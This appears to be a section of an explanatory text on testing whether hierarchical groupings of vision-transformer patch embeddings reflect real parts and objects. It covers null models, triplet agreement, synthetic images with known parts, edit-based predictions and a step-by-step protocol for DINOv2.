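People and models can also agree because both respond to the same obvious features in the photograph, such as the contrast between a white mug and a dark table. Adeli and colleagues compared nine trained models but didn't include an untrained network or a read-out based on colour and distance, so we can't tell how much of the agreement required learning. They also trained the read-out on human reaction times, so some of the agreement comes from the read-out. Differences between the models are safer evidence because every model had the same kind of read-out.

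Agreement with human judgments is good evidence that embeddings contain the information people use to group objects, but much weaker evidence that a particular set of groups describes how the model organises the image. The most informative cases are those where the read-out's groups differ from people's. If a read-out groups a mug with its shadow and people don't, one can alter the shadow and check whether the model's prediction for a hidden piece of the mug changes more than it does after an equally large change to another nearby patch of table. If it does, grouping the mug with its shadow describes the model better, even though it would lower the score on benchmarks of human agreement.

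## Testing a hierarchy without human labels

Altering a mug's shadow can settle a dispute about one group, but the tree for an image of 196 patches contains 195 merges, too many to check one by one. Researchers can test a whole tree or level by comparing it with null models, examining it under changed conditions, using images built from known parts, and checking its predictions in new experiments. None of these tests needs outlines drawn by people, but a misleading tree can pass any single test.

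### Null models

A null model provides the score that a tree would get without the structure in question. The number of levels is useless as a score, because every binary tree over 196 patches has 196. *Persistence* is better. It measures how long a partition survives as merging continues:

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{h_{\text{end}}-h_{\text{start}}}{h_{\text{root}}} .$$

A partition's persistence is $(h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}})/h_{\text{root}}$, where the partition appears at height $h_{\text{start}}$ and changes at $h_{\text{end}}$, and the tree is complete at $h_{\text{root}}$. If average linkage builds a tree from only the four mug patches of the six-patch example, the division into handle and body lasts from 0.15 to 0.375, where the tree is complete, so its persistence is 0.60. To judge whether 0.60 is high, one builds many null trees with the same linkage, takes the most persistent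 partition from each, and counts how many reach 0.60. If the real partition was also chosen as the best of several candidates, the null partitions must be chosen the same way.

Shuffling the patches freely gives too weak a null. In the earlier mug picture, with 6 handle patches, 34 body patches and 156 table patches, more than 90% of neighbouring pairs would show the same thing, compared with about 66% after a free shuffle. Any division of the grid into a few compact blobs would also beat 66%, so the comparison only confirms that photographs are smooth. Shuffling the embeddings after the network has computed them is no better. It preserves every similarity and only relabels the leaves, so the persistence does not change.

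An *untrained network* with the same architecture and random weights is a stronger null. Its embeddings reflect the pixels, so it shows how much of the tree comes from the photograph and the architecture. But a standard vision transformer learns which positions are neighbours during training, so an untrained one lacks those location signals. A trained network's tree could therefore beat this null by splitting a plain wall into centre and border, without describing any object.

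A null test with *scrambled images* keeps the trained weights and changes the input. One method breaks a photograph into waves of different widths and directions, then shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its strength. The result looks like coloured clouds. Pixel values change about as quickly with distance as before, but the objects and their edges are gone. A tree that beats this null depends on how the parts of the photograph are arranged, though perhaps only on its edges. The clouds are also unlike the training images, so the model's embeddings of them could be odd.

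The third null removes the photograph entirely and keeps only the fall of similarity with distance. One measures the average cosine similarity at each distance $d$ in other photographs, over all pairs of patches, and fits a curve. The exponential form that Singal fitted to probe scores would be a reasonable choice here too. Artificial embeddings with this decay are the rows of

$$X=LZ,\qquad LL^{\top}=K,\qquad K_{ij}=a\,e^{-d_{ij}/\lambda}+c\ \ (i\neq j),\qquad K_{ii}=1,$$

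where $Z$ is a table of independent random numbers with $m$ columns. Each sample contains smooth random blobs that a clustering algorithm will readily turn into "parts".

The number of columns, $m$, affects how much the null similarities vary. The cosine between two unrelated random vectors varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.03 for 1,024 columns and 0.2 for 25. With too many columns, the null similarities stay close to the average curve, and real embeddings will beat them just by being more varied. One should therefore choose $m$ so that the null similarities at a given distance vary as much as the real model's.

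| Null model | What it keeps | What could still explain a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Freely shuffled patches | Content of each patch | Smoothness of any photograph |
| Untrained network | Photograph and architecture | Learned location signals |
| Scrambled image | Trained weights and overall smoothness | Edges in the pixels |
| Distance-only embeddings | Fall of similarity with distance | Shared colour or texture |

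Singal accepts that some decay with distance is expected, because nearby patches have similar features. The paper therefore bases its argument on the part of the signal that does not fade with distance and on the confusion between objects of the same class. Compact groups are likewise expected in a tree, so only structure beyond what the distance-only null predicts needs an explanation in terms of parts or objects.

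### Stability and triplet agreement

A level that belongs to the model should survive changes that have nothing to do with the objects. One can move the crop by a few patches, repeat the training from a different random start (a different *seed*), read a neighbouring layer or use a different clustering method. To compare the resulting trees, take any three patches. In a binary tree, two of them always join before the third does. *Triplet agreement* is the share of triplets for which both trees join the same pair first:

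$$A(T_1,T_2)=\frac{\text{triplets with the same closest pair in } T_1 \text{ and } T_2}{\binom{n}{3}} .$$

In the six-patch example with the deepened shadow, single linkage joins the body to the table first, and average linkage joins it to the handle first. Six patches make 20 triplets. In 12 of them, two patches come from the same region, such as two handle patches and a table patch, and both trees join those two first. The other eight contain one patch each from the handle, body and table, and the trees disagree on all of them. The trees therefore agree on 12 of the 20 triplets, or 60%. Two random binary trees would agree on a third of triplets on average.

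The two trees agree on 60% of triplets even though they disagree completely about the mug. The problem is worse in the larger mug picture, because its 196 patches make 1,235,780 triplets and only 31,824 of them, or 2.6%, contain a patch from each region. Two trees could differ on every one of these and still agree on 97.4% of all triplets. Conversely, about half of all triplets lie entirely on the table. If two trees agreed about everything except the order of merging within the table, and that order was random, they would agree on only about 67% of triplets. One should therefore calculate agreement only on the triplets that are relevant to the level in question.

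Some trees don't determine which two patches in a triplet are closest. If handle, body and table all attach directly to the root, a triplet with a patch from each has no closest pair. Counting such triplets as agreements would raise the scores of trees that omit levels, so it is better to exclude them and report how many there were.

The choice of clustering methods can also make agreement meaningless. After the trimming that Dreveton and colleagues propose, single, complete and average linkage always give the same tree, even when the input is random numbers, so their agreement is no evidence about the model. Average linkage and repeated normalized cut are more useful to compare because they work differently and can disagree.

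Comparing trees across different crops of an image is a good way to expose false groups that depend on the image frame. If a tree separates the left edge of a picture from the rest, the border between those groups should move when the frame moves. But colour and texture move with the objects, so a tree built from raw colours could be just as stable. DINO models are also trained to produce consistent output across different crops. Their stability is still a property of the model, but it doesn't show that the stable groups are parts.

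The study that found different clusters of images in each run shows why repeating the training is a stricter check. But separately trained models can share errors if they learned from the same data. *In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models that outline organs and bones in CT scans, using 18 chest scans for which no correct outlines existed. For each structure, it measured how well each model's outline matched the volume that all the models had marked. The score was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes.

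All six models outlined the lungs almost identically, with scores above 95%. Scores for the vertebrae ranged from 0% to 95%. Four of the models sometimes merged neighbouring vertebrae or gave them the wrong label, and all four were trained on the same public dataset, which has known faults in its vertebra annotations. The outlines from the other two models agreed at over 90%. A majority vote among the six could therefore have favoured the four that made these errors.

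The four models made somewhat different mistakes on the vertebrae, so comparing them revealed a problem. But on the ribs, all four left a gap next to the spine. If Giebeler and colleagues had compared only those four, they would have found agreement there despite the gap. A fifth model differed from the rest on the heart for a harmless reason. It used a narrower definition that appears to leave out the large vessels. Disagreement therefore needs inspection too, because it may reflect a different convention, much as two people may stop at different depths in the same tree.

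Comparing models trained by different methods on different photographs is a better test of a hierarchy than comparing DINOv3 with a smaller network trained to imitate it, because those two don't provide independent evidence. Even so, most large photo collections share patterns, such as the main object tending to be near the centre.

### Two read-outs that disagree about MAE

Published same-object probes already provide a stability test across read-outs, and the results conflict. Li and colleagues found that a supervised model grouped patches into objects much better than MAE did. Adeli and colleagues found the reverse. Their studies differ in almost every choice:

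| | Li and colleagues | Adeli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Best layer for each model | Last layer |
| Probe | Quadratic | Small neural network on both embeddings |
| Pairs | Random, 72.6% on different objects | Half on different objects, distances matched |
| Photographs | ADE20K | COCO |
| Model size | Large | Base |
| Accuracy, MAE | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy, supervised transformers | 84.2% | 70.6% and 72.2% |

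The raw accuracies are hard to compare because guessing scores 72.6% in one study and 50% in the other. They can be compared roughly by the share of a guesser's errors that the probe avoids. Probes on the supervised models avoid 42% in the first study and 41% to 44% in the second. For MAE, the share rises from 14% to 61%, so MAE's score is mostly what needs explaining.

The choice of layer can't explain the higher score, because Li and colleagues reported MAE's best layer, and moving to the last one could not have improved on it. Matching the distances is also unlikely to explain it, because MAE's embeddings carry a strong location signal and matching removes most of the benefit of knowing where two patches lie.

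Singal used COCO photographs and equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, but kept the quadratic probe and the Large model. MAE still scored close to chance, with an AUC of 0.54 against 0.85 for CLIP. So neither the photographs nor the balance of pairs seems to explain MAE's low score, although Singal tested only one layer per model.

The value of 0.54 is suspiciously low. Singal did not match distances, so a probe that extracted only rough location from MAE's embeddings should have scored higher. The quadratic probe may therefore be missing information that the embeddings contain. Li and colleagues trained their probes with the same learning rate and for 16 passes through the data for every model, and those settings may suit some embeddings better than others. The network that Adeli and colleagues used has more than a million weights and can combine the embeddings in more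 ways than the quadratic probe can.

The reversed ranking could also come from differences between the Base and Large versions of MAE, or between the supervised models, which were trained with different recipes. The trials could matter too. In those that Adeli and colleagues used, one patch is always on an object at the centre of the picture, so a probe might partly answer from the outer patch alone, by recognising whether it lies on a large central object. Training a probe on only the outer patch would measure this shortcut. Running both probes on both sets of pairs, for every layer of the same models, would show which choice reverses the ranking.

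Until someone does this, the higher MAE score deserves more weight. When the test uses matched distances and new photographs, a high score is fairly good evidence that the embeddings contain information about objects, but a low score may only mean that the probe missed it. The ranking of MAE below supervised models is therefore unreliable. DINOv2's lead over both is more reliable because it appears in both studies.

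The studies also seem to disagree about depth. Li and colleagues found that probe accuracy peaked about four-fifths of the way through the Base, Large and Giant versions of DINOv2. Adeli and colleagues, who used plain cosine similarity instead of a trained probe, found that object grouping in DINOv3 grew stronger towards the last layer.

Both can be right, because a trained probe needs only a few informative directions in the embedding, while cosine similarity improves only when object information makes up a large share of the whole vector. That information could be available early and become dominant later. Separating a car from the road also improves cosine similarity, and pairs like this make up most comparisons, so the measure could keep improving while the model loses the difference between two cars.

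The model may also matter. Using a trained probe, Singal found that the decay with distance followed a clean curve in the first quarter of DINOv3 but only in the last third of DINOv2. That comparison covers four layers per model, and the two generations differ in several parts of their design.

The evidence about classes is inconsistent even for a single model. Li and colleagues saw DINOv2-Large merge two identical cars in its late layers. In the same model, Singal found a gap between different-class and same-class accuracy of 13.5 percentage points halfway through and 4.0 at the last layer. The smaller gap could mean that the probe got better at separating individuals of the same class or worse at separating different classes. Reporting both accuracies for each layer would show which happened. Anyone claiming that a model has an object level should therefore name the layer, the probe and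 the kind of pairs tested.

### Images with a known hierarchy

Computer-drawn images come with correct answers, because the program that draws them records every part. Levi and van der Wilk (2025) built such a dataset, *SynDaCaTE*, for testing capsule networks. It has 21 types of object in three categories: lines, characters made of lines, and words made of characters. The program records each object's type and pose. Each task has 60,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples.

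Levi and van der Wilk divide the problem into finding the parts in an image and assembling parts into wholes. They first trained CapsNet and a modern convolutional network to classify single objects, using between 100 and 60,000 images. The convolutional network needed far fewer images. They then trained another convolutional network to predict the pose of every part, and trained new copies of both models on that network's internal activity instead of the images. Both copies learned from far fewer examples than before and did about equally well. CapsNet's main weakness is therefore in finding parts, which fits the earlier result that all of its first-layer capsules responded to every digit.

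A further experiment tested only the assembly step. The models received a correct list of parts from one to three objects, in random order, and had to work out the objects. With at least two layers, a SetTransformer, a network that applies self-attention to unordered lists, had less than a tenth of the error of every other model. Doubling its width made little difference, so a lack of weights does not explain why one layer was not enough. Vision transformers also rely on self-attention, so they are probably capable of assembling parts. However, the SetTransformer was trained on the correct answers, which self-supervised models are not given.

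These experiments score only a model's answers and don't check its internal links. A capsule network could name a character correctly while its routing weights connected the lines to the wrong wholes. One could use the dataset to check these links directly by comparing each line's strongest link with the character it belongs to.

The same kind of image can test a read-out on a frozen model such as DINOv2. The test builds a tree for each drawn word and counts how often lines join their own character before they join a line from another. The lines of one character usually lie close together, so the distance-only null might pass this test too. Overlapping the characters would make the test harder for the null to pass. A read-out can also be tested without images, on embeddings generated directly, some with planted parts and some without. If it misses planted parts, or finds parts where there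 are none, it isn't reliable enough to use on photographs.

The main difficulty is that results may not transfer to natural images. Levi and van der Wilk deliberately leave out noise, shadows, reflections and changes in lighting, some of which cause read-outs to produce false borders in photographs. A correct tree for white lines on a plain background is therefore weak evidence that the read-out will work for a mug on a cluttered table. A wrong tree is also hard to interpret, because a model trained on photographs may do badly on drawings in general. One could move towards photographs in steps, starting with realistic three-dimensional objects built from known parts, then adding texture, shadows and clutter one at a time. The step at which the tree becomes wrong would show what the read-out can't handle.

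Even here, "correct" means matching the program's tree. The designer decided that words consist of characters and that characters consist of lines. A model that grouped all the vertical strokes in a word would have found a real regularity that is not in this tree.

### Predictions that could fail

A tree is more convincing if it predicts something that its author didn't use to build it. The procedure is to write down what the tree implies for an altered image or a changed internal state, along with the result that would count against it, and only then run the experiment. The prediction should also differ from what simpler explanations imply. Suppose a tree for a photograph has a group that covers the mug's handle. Nearness or colour could have produced this group, and edited versions of the photograph can separate the explanations:

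| Change to the photograph | If the model groups parts | If it groups by nearness | If it groups by colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint half the handle blue | Handle stays together | Handle stays together | Handle splits |
| Enlarge the mug several times | Handle stays together | Handle breaks into compact pieces | Handle stays together |
| Lay a spoon across the handle | Visible pieces stay together | Visible pieces separate | Visible pieces stay together |
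| Paint the whole mug one colour | Handle and body stay separate | Handle and body stay separate | Handle and body merge |

No single row rules out both nearness and colour as explanations. If the handle's grouping survives only the first and last changes, nearness is the better explanation. If it survives only the middle two, colour is the better explanation. The edits should look natural, because a crude edit could change the embeddings for unrelated reasons.

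The earlier proposal to shuffle part vectors within and across the handle and body gives a similar prediction about the model's internal state. It is the only test here of whether the model uses the level, because the edited photographs test only what the embeddings contain.

A prediction is weak evidence if almost any result would count as a success. If, as Singal suggests, the constant part of the fitted curve reflects object class, it should rise and fall with the same-class gap from layer to layer. In DINOv3, both were largest at the earliest of the four layers tested. In DINOv2, the constant fell slightly between the first two layers, from 0.53 to 0.50, while the gap doubled from 6.7 to 13.5 points. Singal concludes that the two move together but calls the pattern illustrative. If a rule had been fixed in advance, such as a minimum correlation over all 24 layers, the same data might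 have counted as a failure.

Other predictions are safe because they follow from something already known. For example, if a probe's scores are known to fall with distance, it will almost certainly be less accurate on large objects, so confirming this adds little.

### A protocol for a part level

Suppose someone claims that DINOv2-Large has a part level. The steps below turn this into a claim that a test could disprove. The numbers are examples, but it is important to set them before looking at the test photographs.

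1. **Write down the claim.** "At layer 18, the patches within an object form between two and six groups, each covering at least 5% of the object, and this partition persists over an unusually wide range of merging heights." Choose the linkage and all other settings on 50 photographs, then leave them alone. To avoid human outlines, find each object by applying normalized cut to the same embeddings.

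2. **Check the read-out on planted parts.** Generate 100 sets of embeddings with parts and 100 without. Continue only if the read-out finds the parts in at least 90 of the first group and reports parts in no more than 5 of the second.

3. **Compare with the null models.** Take 200 new photographs and build 99 trees for each photograph and each null: 99 sets of distance-only embeddings, 99 scrambled images and 99 untrained networks with different random weights. A photograph passes a null if its real partition is more persistent than at least 95 of the 99.

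4. **Change the conditions.** Repeat the reading with shifted crops, with neighbouring layers, with normalized cut instead of average linkage, and with a model trained separately on different photographs. Measure triplet agreement only on triplets with two patches in one part and one in another part of the same object. Require at least 80%, compared with 33% for random trees.

5. **Test the predictions.** Edit photographs that played no role in the earlier steps, as in the table of changes to the mug, and count how often each explanation predicts the result.

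The third step needs a rule for how many photographs must pass, as well as a test against chance. If the real embeddings were no different from a null, about 10 of the 200 photographs would pass that null's test by chance. A count of 20 would be hard to attribute to chance, but 180 photographs would still have no detectable part level. A general claim about the model should require more than half of the photographs to pass the tests against all three nulls.

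In the fourth step, large parts can dominate the result. The mug picture with 34 body patches and 6 handle patches has 3,876 suitable triplets, and 3,366 of them contain two body patches. A tree that broke up the handle completely could still reach 80% agreement, so one should calculate the agreement separately for each part and then average the results.

Failing a step usually leaves a narrower claim that is still worth reporting:

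| Result | Claim that remains |
|---|---|
| No better than distance-only embeddings | The model groups nearby patches |
| No better than an untrained network | The photograph and architecture are enough to produce the groups |
| Changes when the crop moves | The groups depend on how the picture is framed |
| Absent from a separately trained model | This particular model has the level |
| Handle splits when half of it is painted | The groups follow surface colour |

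A model that passes every step has a stable, learned level between patches and objects. The protocol doesn't test whether people would call the groups on that level parts, so someone still has to look at them. They may find that the model divides a mug into rim, shaded side and lit side, with the handle split between the two sides.
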